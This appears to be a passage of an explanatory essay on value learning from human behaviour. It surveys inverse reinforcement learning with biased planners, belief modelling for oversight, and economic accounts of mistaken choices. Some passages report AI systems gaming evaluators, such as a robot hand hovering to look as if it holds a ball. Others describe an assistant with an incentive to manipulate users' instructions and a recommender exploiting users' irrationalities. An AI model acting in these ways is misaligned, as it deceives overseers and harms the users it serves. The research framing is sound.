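The same problem affects people who rate an AI system's behaviour. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, watching on video, approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. A learner that assumed these evaluators could see what the hand was doing would conclude that they wanted it to hover there.

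Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting each rating to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe behaviour as a list of features, each present to some degree, and assume that an evaluator attaches a fixed worth to each feature. Then

her rating = Σ (amount of the feature she believes is present × its worth to her)

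true value to her = Σ (amount actually present × its worth to her),

where each sum runs over all the features. If the learner knows what she believed and what actually happened, it can use her ratings to work out the worths, and then apply them to the real behaviour.

In one of their examples, an evaluator rates computer code and fails to spot a security vulnerability. Suppose valid code is worth 3 to her and a vulnerability −5. A valid program with a vulnerability is then worth −2 to her, but she misses the flaw and rates the program 3. A learner that has inferred from other programs that validity is worth 3, and assumes she saw the vulnerability, will wrongly infer that she does not care about vulnerabilities and assign them a value of 0.

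A learner that accounts for a person missing a flaw will not conclude that she doesn't care about it, but it still can't infer how she values it. If she noticed no vulnerabilities in the programs she rated, her ratings would be the same whether she valued vulnerabilities at −5, 0 or 5. A machine that settled on 5 would start adding vulnerabilities to programs.

One more program can resolve this. If she notices the vulnerability in another valid program and rates it −2, the learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 to her. It can then correct her rating of the program she misjudged. Lang and Forré prove a general result. If nothing else is known about her values, her ratings determine the value of everything the system could do exactly when each possible list of actual features can be built by scaling, adding and subtracting the lists she believed she saw. The learner can therefore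 recover her values even if she is wrong about many programs, as long as her beliefs vary enough and the learner knows what they were.

That knowledge is hard to get, since nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the correct model allows, and if the ratings still leave no ambiguity under it. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested it on people.

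A learner that is free to guess what a rater believed can explain away any criticism. If she rates a program badly, it can suppose that she imagined a flaw, and if she objects to something the system did, it can suppose that she misunderstood. So the learner needs evidence about her beliefs that does not come from the ratings it is trying to explain. For example, if she gives a rating of 3 to a program with a security vulnerability, the learner could point out the vulnerable line and ask her to rate the program again. If her rating drops to −2, she had probably missed the flaw. If it stays at 3, she may not mind vulnerabilities, or she may not understand what an attacker could do with this one. The learner would have to explain the danger to her before it could tell which.

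## How well have criteria been recovered from real and simulated behaviour?

Researchers usually test a value learner by measuring how well it predicts what people do, or by simulating an agent with a known reward and checking whether the learner recovers it. The second test is more direct, but researchers can't run it on real people because nobody knows their true rewards. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this problem. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that experimenters who misunderstood the biases in people's behaviour and reports would stay wrong about what those people really prefer.

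A learner can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still get her values wrong, so prediction is a weaker check than it seems. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. One that infers her goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the task leads to the goal would bring its accuracy below 99%. Designers who chose between the two by accuracy alone would then pick the learner that had her values wrong.

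Researchers worked out the basic methods between about 2015 and 2021, mostly on simulated agents. The methods differ mainly in how much they assume about the planner.

### Listing the biases in advance

A learner can allow for mistakes if its designers list the likely biases and let it estimate how strong each one is. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a bias towards the present. A person with this bias divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. If k is 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (which feels like $3.44) to $100 in 30 days ($3.23), so she will change her mind when the thirtieth day arrives. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated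 one does and may take steps to avoid temptation.

The learner considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, and compares them using Bayes' rule:

P(combination | choices) ∝ P(choices | combination) × P(combination).

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the value of this with a woman who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it lowers her utility by 1, and she puts it off until the last day. One learner assumes that she plans perfectly apart from random noise. After six days of data showing her relaxing, it assigns a very high probability to the finished paper being worth less than 1 to her. When she writes it, the learner's estimate returns roughly to where it began. A perfect planner would have written the paper on the first day or not at all, so the learner attributes all her behaviour to noise. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never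 assigns a high probability to a value below 1.

A person can care about finishing a paper and still put off the work. Suppose the finished paper is worth 2.5 to her, she gets the benefit the day after she does the work, and k is 1. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2, or 0.25. Working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or 0.33, so she decides to wait. She repeats this calculation and waits each day until the ninth, when she can no longer put it off. She works then because 0.25 is better than nothing.

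The woman is imaginary, so there is no true reward to compare with either learner's estimate. The example shows only that the second learner avoids a confident mistake.

Evans and colleagues tested their learner against human judgement. In one of their examples, a person goes to a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and to a vegetarian café on the other. A learner that doesn't model the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their learner gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café and sometimes gives in to temptation on the way. That is not much better than even, and it depends on the noise level assumed at the start.

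They then showed 120 people two trips that suggested a preference for the café, followed by a third that either ended at the doughnut shop or took a detour round it. People gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it, as the learner did. This shows that the learner interprets simple behaviour much as people do, which is useful if people's shared assumptions about one another are right. It doesn't measure how well the learner predicts behaviour or recovers a known reward.

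### Learning the planner from data

Designers cannot list biases they don't know about, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They modelled it as a neural network that takes a reward and an environment and returns a policy. Since any reward fits any behaviour under some planner, they had to add assumptions. One, which they made throughout, was that a person plans the same way in similar tasks.

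In one version, the researchers also supplied the person's reward in each of 7,000 tasks. The learner inferred the planner from those tasks and used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. In the other version, the researchers supplied no rewards but assumed that the person was close to a perfect planner. They first trained the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

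The "people" were 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or biased towards the present, and half of them also made random errors. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the most it could earn. On average, the learner that knew some rewards scored 90% and the one that assumed near-perfect planning scored 86%. The same network scored 80% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67% when it assumed perfect planning. (A learner could score well just by finding the best square on the grid, so 90% doesn't mean that it recovered nine-tenths of the reward.)

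Shah and colleagues nevertheless thought the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit. When the agent was a perfect planner, an exact planning program used in place of the network scored 98%, about ten points more than the learned planners. But this comparison favours the exact program, because the program assumes that the agent plans perfectly. It scored only 9% when the same agent made random errors, and it averaged 72% across all 12 agents, worse than both learned planners.

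The experiment also showed that how well a learner predicts an agent's moves can differ from how well it recovers the agent's rewards. The researchers measured how often each learner predicted the agent's moves on new grids with the same rewards but with walls in different places. These are the results for the agent that planned perfectly.

| Planner used by the learner | Share of possible reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
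|---|---|---|
| Exact planning program | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network first trained on perfect planners | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network trained from scratch along with the rewards | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The model that best predicted the agent's moves had learned almost nothing about the agent's reward. Several moves are often equally good on these grids, so individual moves are hard to predict even when the reward is known. A network that starts with no assumption about the agent's competence can learn its habits but still infer a useless reward.

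### Why some mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues found that a person's reward is often easier to infer when the person is not perfectly rational. They simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that put different weights on speed and other goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching him gave the learner only about 0.3% of the information it needed to identify the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front if he cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged, so watching him gave the learner about half the information it needed.

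Random errors can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational driver takes the river road every evening, whether she values it 0.1 or 10 points more than the motorway. A noisily rational driver with σ at 1 takes it on 52% of evenings if the difference is 0.1 points and on nearly all of them if it is 10, so an observer can estimate how strongly she prefers it from how often she errs.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. Seven of them, each at its most informative strength, gave the learner more information than perfect rationality did. Many other strengths gave it less, especially the extreme ones.

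The learner benefits only if it has a suitable model of the person's irrationality. When it assumed noisy rationality but the person had some other bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for him to consider. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much better. In many cases it was enough to give the learner the kind of bias without its strength, which is encouraging for designers with only a rough psychological theory.

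All of this work tested whether known rewards could be recovered from the behaviour of simulated agents. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but did not test this.

### Four-in-a-row

Board games provide the clearest success with real people. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. According to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used the game to study people with brain damage, it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Nobody can examine them all, so players need some way to judge a position without playing it out.

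In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues published a model of how people judge positions in a board game. The model scores a position by adding the weights of the player's simple features, such as two or three pieces in a line with room for more, and subtracting the weights of the opponent's. If a player gives an open line of three a weight of 4 and an open pair a weight of 1, a position where she has one such line and her opponent has two such pairs scores 4 − 2 = 2.

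The simulated player then looks ahead by taking the most promising line of play so far, considering every legal next move, and scoring the resulting positions. It uses those scores to update the scores of the earlier moves. It repeats these steps until the search ends, then chooses a move. The model also allows for lapses, in which the player overlooks a feature or moves at random. Researchers fit the model to a person by looking for the weights, amount of search and lapse rate that best account for her moves.

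*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that players with hours of practice search for an estimated 636 rounds on average, or roughly five moves ahead. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* reports that the planning model describes people's choices well both in the laboratory and online, but could still be improved. To estimate by how much, the researchers trained neural networks on a very large set of human moves. People's moves vary even in the same position, which limits how well any model can predict them, and the networks' accuracy gives an estimate of that limit.

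Researchers tested this model by predicting behaviour, which is stronger evidence here than it would be in ordinary life because the rules of the game fix the goal. A player is rewarded for winning, so the learner only has to infer how she estimates her chances. In the terms used for Dana's walk, R is given and the learner infers the player's rough version of V. Without a fixed goal, an observer who sees someone leave a line of three unblocked can't be sure whether she missed it or is letting a child win. The rules also fix the dynamics, and both players can see the whole board.

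The weights are therefore estimates of long-run value. A machine that used them as rewards might keep a line of three open instead of winning, just as the fishing robot held its fish instead of landing it.

A planner fitted to experts may not describe the same people in other settings. The study of new games compares the expert model with one that searches less deeply and scores positions more simply, and concludes that people use fast, shallow simulation when a game is new to them. People also adjust how far they look ahead. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants solved puzzles that needed between one and eight steps of planning. For each group of puzzles, people's first plans were most often explained by the model that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzles required.

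### Letting foresight vary

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people consider all the future consequences of each action. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let foresight change from moment to moment. Their method learns a single reward and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps h and uses a learned estimate for anything later. Another network then decides how much each policy counts in a given situation:

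π(a|s) = Σ_h p(h|s) π_h(a|s).

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 52 people who guided a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. In episodes not used for training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. But a network that imitated people without inferring any reward did better than both, predicting 68.9% and 79.4%. A method that must explain actions by a shared reward has less freedom to fit them, but the reward might still be useful when circumstances change, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

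The researchers checked the inferred rewards mainly by comparing them with those of the standard method, and found an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Since the two methods work in largely the same way, they could easily make the same mistakes. A more telling result is that the learned reward favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten types of situation compared, even though people more often stood still in six of them. The game gave points for progress, so the learned reward seems to reflect that people waited because of the traffic and not because they liked waiting. This is some evidence that the method separated aims from behaviour, but it does not show that the method can recover a known reward.

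The estimates of foresight are harder to interpret. People whose foresight varied more reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people had played. On the motorway, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when another car was close ahead. However, repeated training runs on the same data often produced different estimates of who changed their foresight most.

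### People who are still learning what they like

Abdel Sadek and colleagues change the planner differently, letting the person's estimates of what she likes improve while the learner observes her. They prove that an observer cannot always recover her rewards, using the case of a person who watches only thrillers. She may dislike every other genre, or she may like all genres equally and have no reason to switch.

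The outlook is better if she is noisily rational and her estimates approach the truth. She then keeps choosing the other genres occasionally, and the observer can work out the difference in worth from the proportions, as with the driver's two roads:

difference = σ × ln(times she chose the first / times she chose the second).

Suppose thrillers are really worth 1 point more to her than comedies and σ is 1. She chooses her first 20 films at random, then knows her own taste and picks thrillers about 73% of the time. The formula gives a difference of about 0.78 after 100 films and 0.98 after 1,000, because her early random choices make up a smaller share of the total.

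Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved bounds on the observer's error for cases like this, including ones where choices lead to new situations. If her own errors shrink fast enough and she keeps trying every option, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. They conjecture a bound on how far the observer's predicted choice probabilities will be from those she settles into, but have not proved it. The work is purely mathematical, with no test of prediction or recovery on data. The observer also has to know σ in advance. The researchers acknowledge that noisy rationality doesn't capture people's limited ability to work things out.

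### Finding the weights on named values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of named values. The learner first works out what each value means in practice from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives to each value. The agent's total reward is the weighted sum across the values.

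In one test, simulated firefighters balanced professionalism, which includes waiting for the right equipment, against proximity, which means saving people whatever the danger. The researchers chose the weights on these two values, so they could check the learner's estimates against them. Every estimate was within about 0.002 of the true weight.

In the other test, simulated drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, and each put different weights on fuel, comfort and time. The learner reproduced their routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. For one driver, whose true weights were 0 for fuel, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for time, it estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads in this network also save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time will often take the same road as one who wants to save both.

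The error would matter if fuel use and travel time no longer rose and fell together. Suppose a new road saved 0.2 units of time but used 1 more unit of fuel, with no difference in comfort. It would be worth 0.13 more to this driver than her old route, but a machine using the learned weights would score it 0.06 lower and keep her on the old route.

The firefighters' random errors probably helped the learner as well. The firefighters were noisily rational, so how often they took each action carried information about the weights, whereas the drivers always took their best route. The learner also had every agent's complete policy, and its model of how the agents planned suited the simulations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results would carry over to real data.

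### Route preferences from 110 million trips

Barnes and colleagues at Google ran the largest test on real behaviour, described in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Their best model assumes that a traveller chooses noisily over the next ten steps of a route and then follows the best path to the destination. It was slightly more accurate than a model that assumes noisy choice all the way, and it took much less time to train. They suggest that people may plan this way, considering nearby options and roughly estimating the rest of the trip.

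The researchers tested the model on trips from dates not used for training. It matched a driver's whole route 49.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the fastest route and 42.8% for a version of the fastest route with hand-written penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Google's reported improvement of about 16% is the relative increase from 42.8% to 49.6%. One different turn prevents a match, so the researchers also measured how much the predicted and actual routes overlapped. The overlap rose only from 69% to 72%.

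These figures do not show that the model learned what drivers want. It used a neural network to score general features such as distance and road type, but some of its accuracy came from also giving every stretch of road its own adjustable number. In tests on nine cities, adding these numbers raised exact matches from 46.3% to 50.3%. A number fitted to one road gives no information about a road that nobody has driven on yet.

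The trips also came from people who were using Google's navigation. Some of them presumably followed its directions, in which case the model partly learned from Google's earlier advice. Barnes and colleagues accept that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences.

In one example from Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate. The gate is never closed, and drivers went through it to avoid a long, narrow detour. The learned model fitted this behaviour by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty for private roads and produced the right route. If someone later corrected the map but left the learned reward in place, the model would overestimate how attractive that stretch is to drivers.

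## Which recovered criteria are values and which are mistakes?

A learner with a correct account of how a person judges and chooses still has to decide which parts of that account to act on.

Ruth needs a painful treatment every month, and two versions of it work equally well. The long version is the same as the short one, plus five minutes of milder discomfort at the end. After trying both, she asks for the long one. The learner has correctly inferred that Ruth, like many people in the peak-end experiments, judges a past episode by its worst and last moments, so she remembers the long version as less unpleasant even though it contains more discomfort.

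A machine that books her appointments could treat this rule as part of what she values and book the long version, or treat it as a mistake about discomfort and book the short one.

### What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves out

Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is easy only in that it removes the practical obstacles, and Christiano thinks it remains wide open.

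He assumes that many important uses of AI will require better decisions than human experts make. An accurate model of a person only lets a machine mimic her, so to do better, the machine also needs a model of her mistakes. Researchers can't choose that model by how well it predicts, as they normally would, because many ways of dividing the table into aims and mistakes predict it equally well. He also doesn't expect anyone to write the model of mistakes by hand, since describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing all of human behaviour.

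The premise about mimicry is the easiest to question. The table covers every sequence of observations, so it includes what Ruth would say after a year studying research on pain. A machine that acted on her most considered answers could do better than Ruth does on an ordinary day. But the table also includes what she would say after a year with a persuasive salesman. Someone has to decide which answers count as considered, and that requires judging what counts as a mistake, so the argument still holds.

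Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. He doubts this approach could work for designing a city or running a company.

The learner in Ruth's case has the rule she uses as well as the table. The machine that books the long version and the machine that books the short one still make the same predictions about what she will do and give the same explanations for it. They differ only in a normative assumption. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples of such assumptions: that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing; that moral values matter more than tastes; and that people would want to lose their unconscious prejudices.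 Programmers may build in assumptions like these without noticing when they label data or correct "obvious" errors. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete handwritten list would be prohibitively complex, so a general rule that could replace it would help.

### Overruling a choice only when there is evidence of error

Economists have the same problem when they assess policies for people who choose inconsistently. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to define welfare by choices themselves, without asking what objectives lie behind them. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any "ancillary conditions". These are features such as the time of the choice or the order of the options, which may affect what a person chooses but which whoever is judging her welfare treats as irrelevant.

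This ranking cannot go in a circle. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, and we offered the person all three, she would have to choose one of them. But she never chooses an option when one ranked above it is available, and here each option has another ranked above it.

The ranking contains no cycles, but it often leaves two options unranked. For example, the woman comparing four flats takes flat y a quarter of the time when she chooses from the full list, although flat x is cheaper, brighter and nearer. Since she sometimes chooses y when x is available, the ranking does not put x above y, and a machine that followed it could move her into a flat that is worse in every respect. Bernheim and Rangel contrast their approach with that of Green and Hojman, who treat inconsistent choices as compromises between conflicting preferences and judge welfare by what all those preferences agree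 on. Green and Hojman's approach would protect her, but only if the learner knew her separate preferences.

To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel would disregard choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. She might have paid attention to only some of them, forgotten a relevant fact, or forecast the results badly. They would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify these cases. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. We don't infer from this that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood her options when she made it and it contradicts the choices she makes when she understands them.

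It is fairly clear what the pedestrians overlooked, but it is not clear what Ruth overlooked. If her options are treatments of two different lengths, she understood them, because she knows which is longer. If they are two amounts of discomfort, her memory has misled her and her choice is suspect. We cannot decide which description to use by studying how her memory works. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will classify some of these choices differently, and claim only that their framework shows where they disagree.

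They also have to leave out some things that people care about. A planner who must give someone a red car or a green one can ask which she would choose, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. But if a woman wants to pick her own curtains, she cares about doing the choosing herself, which she can't do if a machine picks them for her. Bernheim and Rangel would classify who chooses as an ancillary condition. Action criteria that depend on who acts, like Dana's objection to treading on the grass herself, could be classified the same way.

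### What would a perfect reasoner choose?

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what people would choose if they were free of bias. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe this as what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach pictures each human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

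One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. An economist could explain the gap by supposing that people weigh losses about 2.3 times as much as gains. If this extra weight is a bias, we should divide the sellers' figure by 2.3, which puts both groups' valuations at about $3.12. But we could equally multiply the choosers' figure by 2.3, which puts both at about $7.12. The experiment shows that the valuations are inconsistent, but not which group got the value wrong.

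Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easy to classify. A customer who pays more than necessary for exactly the same electricity has made a mistake, because prices rank the options objectively, but no such ranking exists for mugs or snacks.

They then imagine a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But suppose he can't work out from what he knows how much health is worth compared with enjoyment. He still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and he violates no principle of sound reasoning if he takes it. So there may be no answer to what Joe would choose if he reasoned perfectly and ignored the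 display.

Purifying Ruth's preferences raises a further problem. If she had a perfect memory, the long treatment would lose its advantage, because she would remember every minute of it. But the real Ruth lives with the memories she actually forms, and they may make her dread her next appointment less. So the treatment she would choose with a perfect memory may not be the best one for the real Ruth.

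Defenders of purification reply that they don't need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that purification can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether people's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. Thoma (2020) nevertheless considers their critique powerful. Structural rationality may answer the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle the value of the mug, because a person would be consistent in valuing it at either $3.12 or $7.12 in both situations.

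### Letting people judge their own judgements

Ruth could settle the matter herself. If someone explained her rule to her, she might say she doesn't want to base the decision on her memory, or that she is happy to.

A learner could give a person's second-order judgements, meaning her opinions about her own judgements, authority over her other judgements. It would collect the comparisons she makes in her head between situations that differ in one respect, and weight each by an estimate of how much it matters to her. It would then raise or lower those weights according to her second-order judgements and combine the weighted comparisons into a single score.

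Suppose the patient gives a milder memory a weight of 2 in favour of the long treatment and less time in pain a weight of 1 in favour of the short one, so the long treatment scores higher. If her wish not to be ruled by her memory reduces the 2 to 1.5, the long treatment still scores higher, but if it reduces the 2 to 0.8, the short one does. The learner therefore has to know how strongly she holds this second-order judgement, as well as what it is.

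This approach uses facts about what goes on in a person's mind, so the proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal values does not apply to it. But the designers still have to make the normative assumption that those mental comparisons count as the person's preferences.

Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice between choices is just another choice. Anyone who lets it overrule the others has to justify giving it a higher status. Appealing to a still higher choice starts a regress with no natural stopping point, and each level might contradict the one below. Their example is someone who prefers one option in advance but the other when the time comes. She can choose between these two choices only in advance, while the reward is still distant, so she is not a neutral judge of whether distance improves her judgement.

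Designers could stop at some level and admit that they chose it. That would end the regress, but people's judgments of their own rules are not always reliable. One student in the cold-water experiment doubted his own choice, but one of Tversky's students defended a rule that led to cyclic preferences. The questions can also influence the answers. If Ruth has never thought about how she remembers pain, a learner that asks her about it may create the opinion it was meant to discover.

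### Looking for values in feelings

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues against inferring values from choices. In one task, a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so get the one with two, even though they understand the rule. Someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

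Sotala defines human values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that she comes to value for their own sake. He suggests that the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept at least partly encodes the brain's value function, its estimate of long-run value. These feelings change with circumstances, as such an estimate should. For example, rats usually dislike an intensely salty taste but start to want and like it when their bodies are short of salt.

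The feelings also spread from one situation to others that lead to it. Sotala describes a person who turns down trips to the zoo because she fears snakes, and who later becomes anxious wherever someone might invite her to one. He gives this as evidence that feelings work like a value function, but it is also a reason for a machine not to act on them directly. One that did would shield her from invitations. It could also repeat the fishing robot's error of treating long-run value as reward.

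Sotala partially answers this by separating intrinsic values from instrumental ones, which lose their appeal once they no longer lead to the original reward. A learner could look for feelings that fade in this way. He acknowledges that his proposal makes no new testable predictions yet and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. In Ruth's case, the proposal seems to favour the long treatment, which she thinks of with less dread, even though she dislikes each extra minute while it lasts.

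Another view is that people don't fully know their own values, and that feelings of reward are evidence about what those values are. This fits how people talk, as when someone says, "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I found out I didn't."

A feeling, like any other evidence, can have more than one cause. Ruth feels relieved when she thinks of the long treatment. She may value gentle endings, or her memory may make anything that ends mildly seem better than it was. If each explanation independently has a 1/2 probability of being true, and she feels relief only when at least one is true and always when one is, then relief occurs in three of the four equally likely combinations. She values gentle endings in two of those three, so the relief raises the probability that she values them from 1/2 to 2/3. If she then learns that her memory does work this way, the probability falls back to 1/2,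 because she would have felt relieved whether or not she valued gentle endings.

A learner that reasons like this can discount a feeling without imagining a perfectly rational Ruth. But someone must first decide that the effect of memory is a distortion and not part of what she values. Two people could agree about all of Ruth's feelings and still disagree about whether memory distorts them. People also say that they used to care about something and no longer do, which describes a change in their values rather than a discovery about them. If values change, there may be no fixed set of values for the evidence to converge on.

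### Giving up preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences in general. It also argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. Standard rational choice theory covers how to satisfy preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable.

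They would still let machines learn rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. But they point out that a reward learned from ratings of how well a reply follows instructions does not measure what is good for the user overall. They think a general assistant should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

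A machine could follow the standards of a good nurse without deciding whether Ruth's rule is a mistake. It would tell her that the long treatment adds five minutes of discomfort but leaves a milder memory, and then book whichever treatment she asked for.

This works less well when the person cannot be asked. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. A standard requiring the doctor to act in the patient's interests would not settle which answers to trust. The people negotiating the standards also rely on rules of thumb like Ruth's. But they could agree on who should decide and what that person must disclose, which is probably easier than agreeing on what every patient values.

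### Whose criteria count when they change?

A machine may also change the criteria it is learning. For example, suppose a woman scores an evening of reading at 3 and an evening of a certain game at 1. After one evening with the game, she would score reading at 1 and the game at 5. A machine planning her next ten evenings can give her either ten of reading or ten of the game.

| Criteria the machine uses | Ten evenings of reading | Ten evenings of the game |
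|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 30 | 10 |
| Those she has on each evening | 30 | 46 |
| Those she ends up with | 30 | 50 |

A machine that always uses her current criteria will get her hooked on the game, and so will one that uses her final criteria. Using her initial criteria prevents this. But if the activity were learning the cello, with the same scores, a machine that used her initial criteria would stop her from taking up something she would come to love. So would a machine that required the change to be good by both her earlier and her later criteria. An addiction and a new interest can have the same scores, so the machine also needs information about how the change would come about and whether she would agree to it.

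*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem in general by replacing the single reward function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for things like the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the machine's actions can change. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. It also shows that existing alignment techniques can give a system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways.

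Sotala suggests judging the machine's influence by the person's existing values. If having her mind rewritten would violate those values, the machine must not rewrite it. If it would not, the machine could even nudge her towards the values that are easiest to satisfy. This test could fail if the machine changed her in many small steps. Each step might be acceptable under the values that the previous step produced, even if she would have rejected the final result at the start.

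A system that lets the user decide what it should do can still have an incentive to influence that user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant whose reward at each moment depends on the user's current instructions, and which tries to maximise its total reward over time. It could gain by persuading the user to give it easier instructions. They propose that such a system should compare two outcomes only if the user's instructions would change in the same way and at the same times in both. It would then have no preference between easy and hard instructions, and so no reason to push the user towards either. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

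### Is it dangerous to learn the mistakes first?

Christiano's argument suggests that a learner should first model people's mistakes and then use that model to work out their values. Gorman and Armstrong warn against this order. A system that knows only people's irrationalities can exploit them without giving them anything of value, whereas one that knows only their values can influence them only by offering something they want. A learner still in development does not yet have the right aims, so it could know people's irrationalities but not their values for some time.

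They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender system that chooses one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Let D be the distance between the video's preference features and the user's tastes, and let E be the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Then

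probability of finishing = exp(−D² − E²)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100D².

The benefit is measured against whatever else the user could have done with the time. A video with D² = 0.05 and E² = 0.6 has a benefit of 5, and the user has a 52% chance of finishing it. Another video, with D² = 0.2 and E² = 0.05, has a benefit of −10, but the user has a 78% chance of finishing it. A recommender that has complete information about the user will pick the second video.

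Gorman and Armstrong averaged results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew both preferences and irrationalities got users to finish about 77% of its videos, with an average benefit of about −2.4. One that chose the video each user would like best got users to finish only 46%, but with an average benefit of about 3.

They also tested recommenders that were built to maximise completed videos but started with less information about users. The one given only users' irrationalities did the most harm at first, the one given only their preferences did the least, and the one given neither fell in between. As they learned from what users watched, all three behaved more like the recommender given full information. Starting with users' preferences therefore reduced the harm only temporarily.

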